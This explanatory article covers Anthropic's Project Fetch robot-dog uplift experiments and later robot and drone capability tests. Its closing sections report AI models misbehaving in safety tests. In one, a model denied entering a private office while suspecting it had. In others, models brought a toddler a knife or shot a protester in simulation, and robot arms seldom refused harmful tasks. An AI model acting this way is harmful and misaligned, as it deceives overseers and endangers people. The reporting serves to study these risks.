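# Project Fetch: Anthropic's robot-dog experiments on how much AI helps with physical tasks

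## Uplift studies and why Anthropic ran one with a robot dog

Project Fetch is an experiment in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, had two small teams of its own staff program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, while the other could rely only on the internet and its own members. The trial took place in August 2025, and Anthropic published the results in *Project Fetch* on 12 November 2025.

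Project Fetch randomly assigned eight people, none of them robotics experts, to work with or without Claude. This random assignment makes it an uplift study, a kind of experiment Anthropic had already used extensively in its work on biological risk.

### Computing uplift

Uplift is the difference in performance between people who have access to an AI system and comparable people who do not. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who avoid it, so a simple survey of users and non-users would mix up the effect of the AI with these existing differences. Randomly assigning access makes the two groups comparable, at least on average and in large groups.

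Anthropic ran one such trial in virology and reported it in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 (a system card is the document of test results that a developer publishes with a model). PhD-level experts had to write out a laboratory protocol, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Deloitte, a consultancy, designed the trial and the scoring rubric. Uplift here is a ratio of two averages:

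uplift = mean score with the model ÷ mean score without it

The experts with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, and Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.97, which implies that the internet-only group averaged about 0.34. In earlier trials of the same kind, the uplift was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Each of those ratios uses its own trial's control group because the trials differed in length. Participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the extra time also helped the people without Claude. The published figures imply that the Opus 4 control group averaged about 0.27. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by that lower baseline would have given an uplift of roughly 2.4. Anthropic had decided in advance to treat anything above 2 as an important signal of growing capability. The uplift was just under 2 when calculated with the Opus 4.5 trial's own control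 group.

A ratio also omits the baseline. If 1% of people succeed unaided and 3% succeed with aid, the uplift is threefold, but the gain is two percentage points. Both numbers are worth asking for when someone quotes an uplift figure.

Where the outcome is time rather than a score, the arithmetic changes slightly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses the percentage change in completion time:

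S = (expected time with AI ÷ expected time without AI) − 1

An S of −50% means people with AI need half the time, zero means no difference, and +100% means they need twice as long. Project Fetch's main result was that the team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks both teams completed, which is an S of about −50%.

### Two larger trials, and how uplift can vanish

METR used that formula in a trial of software developers that ran from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 developers contributed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers matter much less than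 in Project Fetch, where each person was randomly assigned to a single condition.

The result was +19%. Developers took longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%.

The developers did not notice that AI had slowed them down. Before starting, they forecast that it would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Machine learning researchers and economists whom METR asked for predictions were further off, forecasting reductions of 38% and 39%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI in particular, since they estimated the work itself reasonably well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6.

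METR's trial is a reason for caution about self-reports, which make up a good deal of the evidence on AI and productivity, including some of Anthropic's. In the company's survey for the Opus 4.5 system card, 9 of 18 heavy users among its staff reported that the model at least doubled their productivity. They may be right, but I would not accept that from their reports alone.

 Project Fetch does better on this point, because observers timed the teams with stopwatches.

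Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. The developers knew their code very well, the projects were large (over a million lines on average), and the AI's output was unreliable enough that developers accepted less than 44% of it. The AI also lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects, and over-optimism probably led people to use it where it did not help. Almost none of this applies to someone writing a short program for an unfamiliar robot. Becker and colleagues note that their results are consistent with substantial speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, so the slowdown in their trial does not conflict with the speed-up in Project Fetch.

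The trial also shows that random assignment can leave groups unequal. The raw averages showed a slowdown of 34%, but the tasks in which the coin flip allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. The published 19% comes from a regression that corrects for difficulty. A single split of eight people can leave a much larger imbalance than the trial's 246 coin flips did.

METR started a second round in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). Developers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%), and new recruits took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but both intervals include zero.

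METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the study was missing some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be the ones AI helps most, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the estimate.

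One way around the refusals is to give everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures the advantage of one model over another, but not how either compares with no AI at all.

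The other large trial took place in a physical laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without large language models for eight weeks. Both groups could use the internet. The main outcome, registered in advance, was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, which on its face is negative uplift.

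That number is too imprecise to rely on. With nine successes in total, its confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so language models could have greatly hurt or greatly helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the fact, they estimated that language models raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but that interval also includes no effect (0.74 to 2.62). People with language models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Together, these results suggest that language models helped modestly, but rarely enough for a novice to finish.

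Over the eight weeks, participants without language models became more convinced that the models would have helped them, while those who had them became less convinced that the models were helping. Both groups rated YouTube above any single model.

Results were very different for biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so uplift can understate what a model can do, because it also depends on the person's skill at getting help from the model. The gap between the two biology results makes a robot an interesting test, because programming one is mostly done on a computer but the program then has to work in the physical world.

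Trials on the scale of the laboratory study are slow and expensive. One of its senior authors, writing for METR (2026), put the cost at $1.9 million and said that four new frontier models came out while it ran. Project Fetch took one day and eight Anthropic employees, but its results were much less precise.

### The robot and the two levels of control

The robot dog was a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot that can walk as soon as it is switched on. It has a video camera and a lidar, a sensor that uses laser light to measure distances to its surroundings. An operator can steer it with a handheld controller or a phone app, and it comes with built-in tricks such as backflips. A programmer can instead connect a laptop to read the sensors and send commands.

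Those commands are a form of high-level control. The program sets the robot's destination or speed, and existing software moves the joints. During the trial, one team commanded its robot to walk forward at one metre per second for five seconds. A person can write such an instruction without specifying how the joints should move or knowing how a four-legged robot keeps its balance.

Low-level control means setting the forces or positions of the joints directly, or writing or training the software that does so. That software, called a control policy, is often a neural network that turns sensor readings or simple commands into joint movements. The Go2 already has a control policy for walking, and the teams in Project Fetch built on it.

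A team still has to connect to the robot, get usable data from its camera and lidar, and write a program that recognises a ball. For the robot to fetch the ball without a human driver, the program also needs closed-loop control, which means it repeatedly acts, observes the result and corrects its next action. These are software and perception problems, so solving them doesn't show that a team, or Claude, could teach a robot to walk.

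### Why fetch, and why a robot dog

Anthropic wanted to know how an AI model that runs on computers might come to affect the physical world. In its earlier Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office, and people did the physical work. Anthropic describes the robot dog experiment as the natural next step, with robots replacing the people.

Anthropic chose fetch partly because it could not easily take staff away from their jobs for more than a day. It wanted a task that would fill the day without being too hard for everyone. If neither team had made progress, the experiment could not have detected uplift even if Claude was helping. In the laboratory trial, success rates were so low in both groups that the main comparison was not very informative.

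Anthropic already had a related test among its checks on whether Claude could automate AI research. In it, the model must train a simulated four-legged robot to move, using reinforcement learning (a method in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward). The task involves low-level control, since its product is a control policy. The passing score is based on expert performance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May, reports results on a scale where that threshold equals 1. Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.08, while Opus 4 reached 1.25 in its best run but generally stayed well below the threshold.

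Anthropic drew on those results when it explained Project Fetch. Claude could not yet do the simulated task truly autonomously, so it made sense to test it working with people, and it had enough room to improve that the experiment would be worth repeating. Anthropic also expects that AI will often go on to do alone the tasks it helps people with today, so measuring uplift gives a rough forecast of what AI will later do by itself.

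The room for improvement in simulation shrank quickly. In the Opus 4.5 system card, published the same month as the Project Fetch post, Anthropic reported a best score of 19.48 against a threshold of 12, or about 1.6 on the earlier scale. The median run also passed, which matters more than the best score because Opus 4 had managed only an isolated success. Anthropic described the group of tests that includes this one as "saturated or close to saturated" and no longer useful for ruling out dangerous capability. However, both system cards report only the easy variants, and Anthropic equates the threshold with about four hours of human effort. Simulation also leaves out the work of connecting to a real robot, which the team without Claude had still not managed by its lunch break on the day of the trial.

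## The June 2026 rerun: Claude working without a team

Before the August 2025 trial, Anthropic checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the tasks with no people involved. It could not, because it got stuck connecting a laptop to the robot, a step the rest of the programming depends on. Team Claude-less, the four people who worked without Claude, got stuck on the same step. On 18 June 2026 Anthropic published a follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two*, in which a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, did most of the same tasks almost alone.

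The model ran in Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write files and run commands on a computer. Anthropic set the model's reasoning effort to the maximum and ran three trials. One researcher plugged the laptop into the robot, entered the opening prompt, and approved Claude's proposed commands and each move to the next task. The researcher could have stopped a dangerous command but did not write code or suggest an approach.

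When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April, it described the model as less broadly capable than Claude Mythos Preview, whose release it was limiting. The researchers also tried Mythos Preview on the robot, but left it out of the results because the experiment's set-up and the way Anthropic served that model ruled out a like-for-like comparison.

The human teams had faced eight tasks, and the rerun kept six. Anthropic dropped the first task, in which people steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller, because Claude cannot hold one. It also dropped a later task, in which a person fetches the ball using the newly written control program, because the time would have depended on the researcher's driving. The researcher did confirm that Claude's program worked. The six remaining tasks were connecting to the camera, connecting to the lidar, writing the control program, plotting the robot's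 path, detecting the ball and fetching it autonomously.

### Times, code and reliability

Both human teams had completed the first four of those tasks. Team Claude, the four people who had the model, took 181 minutes in total and Team Claude-less took 361. Opus 4.7 took 9 minutes 35 seconds, or 9.58 minutes:

361 ÷ 9.58 = 37.7

181 ÷ 9.58 = 18.9

By Anthropic's timings, Opus 4.7 was nearly 38 times as fast as the team without Claude and nearly 19 times as fast as the team with it. The ratio between these figures, about 2, is the uplift from the 2025 trial, so only one of them is new information.

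Team Claude also detected the ball. It took 264 minutes to complete all five tasks, while Opus 4.7 took 12 minutes 7 seconds, about 22 times faster. Subtracting the totals for the other four tasks leaves 83 minutes for Team Claude on ball detection and about two and a half minutes for Opus 4.7, roughly 33 times faster. Anthropic's headline figure of "about 20 times faster" than the fastest human team is a fair rounding of the four-task ratio (18.9) and the five-task ratio (22).

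All of these are ratios of total times, so the slowest tasks affect them most. Connecting to the lidar took Team Claude-less until near the end of the day. One member kept working on it while the others moved on, so the 361 minutes may count some of the same hours twice. Anthropic also reports a more reliable figure, a minimum speedup. Opus 4.7 was at least ten times faster on every task that at least one human team finished.

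Opus 4.7 wrote 1,045 lines of code, about a tenth as many as Team Claude and slightly fewer than Team Claude-less. Much of it worked on the first try, unlike either team's code. Team Claude's members had often tried several solutions to the same problem in parallel, so its higher count probably includes a lot of abandoned work.

Times varied little between the three trials, except that one ball-detection trial took substantially longer than the others. Anthropic thinks this is probably because Opus 4.7 defaulted to an outdated object-detection algorithm, although it found a way around the problem.

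Anthropic calls Claude "now quite reliable" on the tasks it can do. Three trials are weak evidence of reliability on any single task, since a model that succeeded only 37% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all three. Success on all five tasks makes such a low rate unlikely. But every trial used the same kind of robot and the same starting arrangement, so the results are better evidence that Claude can repeat this job than that it could do a similar one on unfamiliar hardware.

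### The failure at the final task

Opus 4.7 did not fetch the ball. It could position the robot behind the ball to knock it towards the patch of fake grass that served as home base, but it controlled the pushes poorly.

A beach ball is light, and a push slightly off-centre sends it rolling away at an angle. Bringing it back takes closed-loop control, because the operator has to judge how far the ball has strayed after each push and adjust the next one. People using a handheld controller learned to do this after some practice and mistakes. A program needs rules written in advance that make the same corrections by turning each new camera image into a movement.

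Team Claude had reached about the same point in 2025, with a robot that could find the ball, walk to it and move it around but not bring it back. The newer model therefore got no further on the hardest task than four novices had with the older one. It was measurably better only in speed, on tasks that at least one human team had already completed.

An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience than the 2025 volunteers wrote a program that made the robot fetch the ball autonomously, so the robot itself was not the obstacle. Anthropic considers it very likely that current Claude models could do the same with more time and additional scaffolding (software around the model that gives it tools and structure). That may well be right, but the rerun did not test it.

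### How far the comparison holds

The model in the rerun was newer than the one in the trial, and it worked without a team. The table gives the result for each combination, with times for the four tasks that both human teams completed.

| Model | Working alone | Working with a team of four |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | Stuck on connecting to the robot | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 9 minutes 35 seconds | Not tried |

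The 18.9-fold ratio compares Opus 4.7 alone with a team using Opus 4.1, so it mixes the effect of a better model with the effect of removing the people. Only a test of a team using Opus 4.7 could separate the two effects. Such a team might well have been slower than the model alone. In Zhang's biology study, models alone often beat the novices using them. On the final task, though, people might have improved the result.

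The comparison looks weakest on the connection tasks. A Go2 can be connected to in several ways, and incorrect claims online led Team Claude-less to discard the easiest one early. The team eventually needed a hint from the organisers. In the rerun, the researcher had already connected the laptop by cable. The University of Southampton's *ROS2 Control*, a guide for people who use its Go2, describes connecting by Ethernet cable or Wi-Fi, and the cable gives access to more of the robot's data. InDro Robotics' *System environment*, another set-up guide, begins with the cable. The researcher may therefore have already made the choice on which Team Claude-less lost hours. This is an inference, because Anthropic has not named the route that the team discarded.

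Connecting to the robot takes more than a cable, however. On Southampton's robot, the user also has to give the laptop a fixed network address, because the robot does not assign one, and match the version of the messaging software that the robot runs. Anthropic also credits Opus 4.7 with quickly identifying the best of several ways to connect to the sensors. Opus 4.7 was also at least ten times faster at writing a control program, plotting a path and detecting a ball, and the cable cannot explain that because those tasks come after the connection.

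Opus 4.7 may also have learned about Project Fetch in training. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for the model's training data, two months after the post about the first trial appeared. That post contains no code and does not identify the easiest way to connect to the robot. The most useful parts would have been the list of tasks and a few warnings, such as the trouble Team Claude's robot had spotting a green ball on green fake grass. Newer technical guides to the Go2 could have helped more. The model's use of an outdated detection algorithm is weak evidence that it was not following a recent guide, at least for that task.

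The human times also include work that Claude did not have to do. Four people new to robotics had to read about the robot, agree on a plan and keep track of one another's progress. Team Claude, for example, lost time by abandoning a path-plotting solution that was almost right. It is fair to count such delays when the choice is between Claude and a team of novices. They would matter much less for a roboticist who had set up a Go2 before, but Anthropic gives no times for such a person.

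The most reliable comparison is between the two models working alone. Opus 4.1 failed at the first programming task, while Opus 4.7 completed five of the six in about twelve minutes. Human learning and coordination can't explain that difference. Some of it could come from the cable, if Opus 4.1 had to work without one, and some from newer training material. The 2025 check was also much less formal than the rerun. Even so, a cable and a blog post in the training data would not be enough to produce a working ball detector, and it is hard to see how they could explain most of the change. The exact multiples deserve much less weight, and none of them measures uplift, because nobody in the rerun was doing the tasks with Claude's help.

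### From assistance to autonomy

Anthropic presents the two experiments as part of a sequence in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models can largely do the work themselves. Anthropic reports seeing the same pattern in cybersecurity.

Anthropic predicted this sequence in its November 2025 post, and many such patterns lack that support. It summed up the prediction as "uplift often precedes autonomy", and this came true within a year for five of the six tasks in the rerun.

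There is less evidence for the middle step, in which people help models. The researcher in the rerun plugged in the laptop and approved commands, but neither experiment measured how much a person adds when the model does most of the work. The tasks also don't all move through the sequence at the same time. Anthropic accepts that a person steering the robot may still do better than Claude at some of them. A novice could now have Claude write the control program in a few minutes, then use it to drive the robot to the ball. That would be a larger uplift than Team Claude had, and it would be possible because Claude had become autonomous at one part of the job.

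Anthropic also draws a comparison with programming, where models first used existing text-editing tools and now build their own software tools. It thinks it would be unwise to rule out the same progression in hardware. The rerun provides no evidence for the second step, because every task used the robot's existing walking software. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested low-level control separately.

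The original version of Anthropic's post about the rerun, preserved in a copy on a link-sharing site, misdated the first trial to August 2024. Anthropic corrected the year to 2025 on the day of publication, but InternetUA's *Claude перевершив людей у керуванні робопсом* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from two days later, repeats the error. Readers who rely on that date will think the progress took 22 months, when only ten separate the trial from the post. The report also says Claude's code was ten times shorter than the human teams' code, which is true only of the comparison with Team Claude.

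Anthropic attributes the gain to much more general scaling, not to a concerted effort to improve its models at robotics. If so, other developers' general-purpose models should be acquiring similar skills, even if those developers have no interest in robots. Outsiders cannot check what went into the training, but the company's products are at least consistent with its account. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (2026) dates Anthropic's first step into physical AI to late August, two months after the rerun appeared. That step was a framework for connecting language models to laboratory and factory equipment, the kind of task Opus 4.1 had been unable to get past a year earlier.

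## Later robot and drone tests, and the debate about risk

The robot dog could already walk in both rounds of Project Fetch, so neither round tested how well a model can move the joints itself. Berman and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in July 2026. They gave twelve models from five developers control of several simulated robots: simple balancing toys, a Unitree Go2, a humanoid and a robot arm. They also tried some models on a real Go2.

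### Four ways of controlling a robot

The models had up to four ways to control each robot, which differ in how much of the work existing software does.

| Way of control | The model's job | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Choose every force or movement, one step at a time | Models completed 0 to 5.5% of robot-arm tasks |
| Writing a controller | Write a program that turns sensor readings into movements, then run it | The best models balanced the Go2 for nearly two seconds |
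| Training a control policy | Set up reinforcement learning and use the network it produces | Newer models did reasonably well at making the Go2 stand, but none got the humanoid up |
| Supervising a control policy | Send high-level commands to a network that someone else trained | The best model scored 54 out of 100 at steering the Go2 |

Berman and colleagues also calculated a composite score across all the robots and tasks except steering the Go2. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest score, 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview the highest, 0.389. The score more than tripled between these two models, which Anthropic released about a year apart.

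A change in the controls can matter even more than that. Mythos Preview had the best direct-control result with the robot arm, succeeding in 11 of 200 attempts (5.5%). On a smaller set of ten tasks with the same arm, its success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a cursor over the camera image to find out which object was there and how far away it was. Berman and colleagues conclude that testing a model in isolation will understate what it can do once someone connects it to good robot software.

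But a language model can lose some of the benefit of good software by overruling it. In another test, a specialised network called MolmoAct proposed each arm movement, and the language model could accept, edit or replace the proposal. Every language model did much better this way than under direct control, but worse than MolmoAct did alone. Mythos Preview overrode MolmoAct too often and scored below two older Claude models. However, on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not complete at all, Mythos Preview was the only model to succeed in a significant share of attempts.

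Legged robots also fall over while the model works out its next command. Real-time control of their joints takes about 83 commands a second. Even without extended reasoning, models managed only 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. Berman and colleagues therefore paused the simulation between commands, so their direct-control results for legged robots are a best case. In September, a Chinese technology report, 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), said that an attempt to have OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly control a four-legged robot's walk, at 50 commands a second, lasted five seconds.

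A model can avoid some of the delay by writing a program to do the fast part. In *VICTR* (2026), a paper on robot arms, Astra wrote software that sent the arms 30 targets a second. Astra then had to plan only the next one to three seconds of movement at a time. *VICTR* reports that Astra was a capable planner, but that physical execution was still the weak point.

Berman and colleagues asked models to steer the real Go2 once round the office corridors using only its camera. Every model failed, and slow commands were not the main reason. Some models didn't recognise the opening where they needed to turn. Others lost track of whether they had already turned, and went the wrong way. On one walk, Claude Opus 4.6 judged that a small bin was out of the robot's path, but the robot caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres.

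These trials were informal, but the simulations showed a similar weakness. Giving the model a compass reading improved its steering in every configuration tested, while most changes to the camera image made little difference. The models often interpreted the images well enough but failed to track their position or heading.

### Finding and following a person with a drone

Anthropic and Andon Labs' *Project Pilot* used a task with more obvious potential for abuse. A drone had to find a specific person in an office and follow them, which could be useful in search and rescue but also in unlawful surveillance. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, divided the job into five sub-tasks: mapping the office, locating the drone on the map, navigating, detecting the person and following them. It then tested 15 models on simulated versions of these sub-tasks, in a benchmark called Drone-Bench.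 Andon's staff, who were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, set the baseline by working with AI coding agents.

Claude Fable 5 was the best model, passing the baseline on everything except mapping, where it reached about 47% of the baseline score. On the real drone, it was noticeably better than the baseline at detecting and following a person, but it could not get from one room to another because errors in its map carried over into navigation. In one flight, it steered into a wall that it had misidentified as a doorway.

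The simulated results above come from the best of ten runs. On average, Fable 5 reached the baseline on only three of the five sub-tasks. Across the models, average performance trailed the best runs by about six months.

Anthropic and Andon Labs regard mapping as the remaining obstacle, and expect models to start succeeding at the whole job suddenly once one can map. Steady progress on the parts can indeed look like a jump in the whole, but all five parts have to work in the same flight. If each worked 80% of the time, independently of the others, the whole job would succeed only about a third of the time. Average runs are therefore a better guide than the best runs to when a model could do the whole job dependably. The test was also fairly easy in some respects, with a slow drone, a single floor plan and few people.

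### Newer models and robot arms

The July figures for direct control of robot arms were out of date by September. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 42 simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each. Astra chose every target position for the arms, and ordinary path-planning software moved them there. Its average success rate was 22.5%, while the best of the 40 specialised robot policies on the benchmark's public leaderboard averaged 19.3%. The comparison slightly favours Astra because it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages, and the specialised policies did not.

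GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, averaged only 0.9% with the same controls. This qualifies the lesson from July that how a model controls a robot matters a great deal, because the scores of two models with identical controls can still differ by a factor of 25.

Astra's success rate averaged 31% on open-ended tasks and 4% on those that needed precision. It pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of attempts, while no specialised policy reached 1%. Opus 4.7 had failed at pushing the beach ball in June, but a ball, unlike a block, can roll between pushes. Astra also had trouble with moving objects, and in one trial it missed an item on a conveyor belt. In tests on a real arm, it again did worse at precise work. According to 机器之心, it put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20.

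XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, tests models on 16 tasks with real two-armed robots and repeats each task 30 times. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that by November GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, compared with 19.6% for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, two months earlier. GPT-6.2 Astra also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a company that evaluates robot systems, combines results from several benchmarks and credits GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 with speeding up progress. In August, the best system could complete 25% of the tasks at least four times out of five on the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest. By November that share had reached 43%, after rising only eight percentage points in the previous year. Most tasks on real robots remain unsolved,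 and the most capable systems are also the most expensive to run.

Most of this evidence comes from robot arms, which can stay still while a model computes its next action. It does not show that the newest models could keep a legged robot upright or steer a Go2 around the office.

### The arguments about risk

Anthropic expects models to later do on their own the robot tasks they now help people with, and thinks that progress could be abrupt. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out which AI capabilities call for stronger safeguards, the company tracks whether models can automate AI research. Models that could do so might quickly become much better at robotics and many other things. In the July tests, newer models trained better control policies than older ones in sessions of up to four hours, but none of those policies could get a humanoid off the floor, so the models were still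 some way from automating robotics research. However, the difference between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shows that robotics skill can jump from one model to the next, whatever the cause.

Project Pilot's argument requires fewer assumptions. While a model is unreliable, a person who checks its work saves money by catching expensive mistakes. Once the model reliably matches a competent team, that person starts to look like a cost. Anthropic and Andon Labs point to programming, where people at first approved nearly every action a coding agent took, but within months trusted agents with long tasks. The six-month lag between best and average runs adds to the danger, because a buyer who has seen an impressive demonstration could remove the human check while the typical run still fails.

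The technology magazine WIRED remarked in its coverage of the first trial that speculating about worst cases is part of Anthropic's brand, which is a good reason to look for evidence from outside the company. University researchers and XDOF have both measured large capability gains using a competitor's models, but their results don't settle how dangerous those gains are.

WIRED also spoke to George Pappas, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, who was concerned about misuse and mishaps but noted that language models depended on other software to act through a robot. Models still need such software to walk a robot, but this gives limited protection because it is already available for most commercial four-legged robots. Models can also write some of the missing software, as Opus 4.7 did when it built a ball detector in June.

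Phillip Isola, a computer scientist at MIT, worries more about how many robots a model could control than about how good any one robot becomes. Developers usually build a robot's intelligence for a particular machine and run it on that machine, so each new kind of robot takes deliberate engineering. A language model runs in the cloud and is not specific to any robot. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) argues that a software update could therefore put an existing robot under a model's control without new sensors, motors or processors. Every improvement to the model would then reach all the robots it controls at once.

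Isola accepts that delay and unreliability still hold this back, especially where safety is critical, but suspects that both can be overcome. He also warns that hackers could exploit the connection between model and robot. In early September he considered robots run by language models far less capable than dedicated systems. The leaderboard result later that month weakens that point for general-purpose arm control, although a 22.5% success rate would be useless in a factory. His argument about how fast the technology will spread does not depend on language models being the best controllers, as long as they are good enough to be worth connecting.

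### Unsafe behaviour in tests

If models do spread to many robots, their behaviour in ordinary situations will matter as much as their skill. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models in six everyday scenarios, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. In the simulation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had.

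Bhamidipaty and colleagues attribute much of the bad behaviour to models failing to understand their surroundings. Better perception might fix many of these mistakes, but it would not stop a model from denying something it already suspects is true. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the percentages do not estimate how often a household robot would misbehave. The results do show that good behaviour in a text conversation is weak evidence of good behaviour in a robot.

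Refusals were also rare when people asked for something harmful. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reported on a test by the research group Robocurve in which three AI systems controlled real robot arms. In 300 trials of hazardous tasks, the systems explicitly refused 22 times, and 20 of those refusals came from one model on one task. If the trials were split evenly across the three systems and five tasks, each combination had 20 trials, so that model probably refused this task every time. One of the three systems was a specialised robot policy, which may have had no way to refuse.

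Behaviour varies a lot between models. In a simulation described in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), GPT-5.6 controlled an armed delivery robot and, in 21 of 30 runs, shot a protester who was blocking its way. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

### Connecting robots and paying for them

How soon these results matter outside a laboratory depends partly on how easily people can connect models to machines. The Model Hardware Standard, a framework Anthropic previewed in August 2026, gives an AI agent a common way to read from a device, send it commands and learn its safety limits. It works with any device that has a programmable interface and with models other than Claude. Anthropic says the standard cuts weeks or months of specialist work to hours or minutes.

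That removes much of the engineering effort that Isola expects to disappear, so Anthropic is helping to bring about the change whose risks it describes. It plans to develop safety tests with its first partners before making the standard open source. Expert oversight is still necessary. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by foam in protein samples for software bugs, and researchers had to guide it to the real cause.

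Cost is a much bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can already perform three-quarters of physical job tasks in the United States, though mostly in limited settings. They are cost-competitive with human workers for only 0.3% of those tasks, although the key findings also give 0.3% as a share of job tasks in general, so the base is unclear. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. The estimate is useful for judging how soon employers will replace workers with robots, but it is much less relevant to misuse, because someone who wants to follow a person with a drone has no reason to compare the drone's price with a worker's wage.
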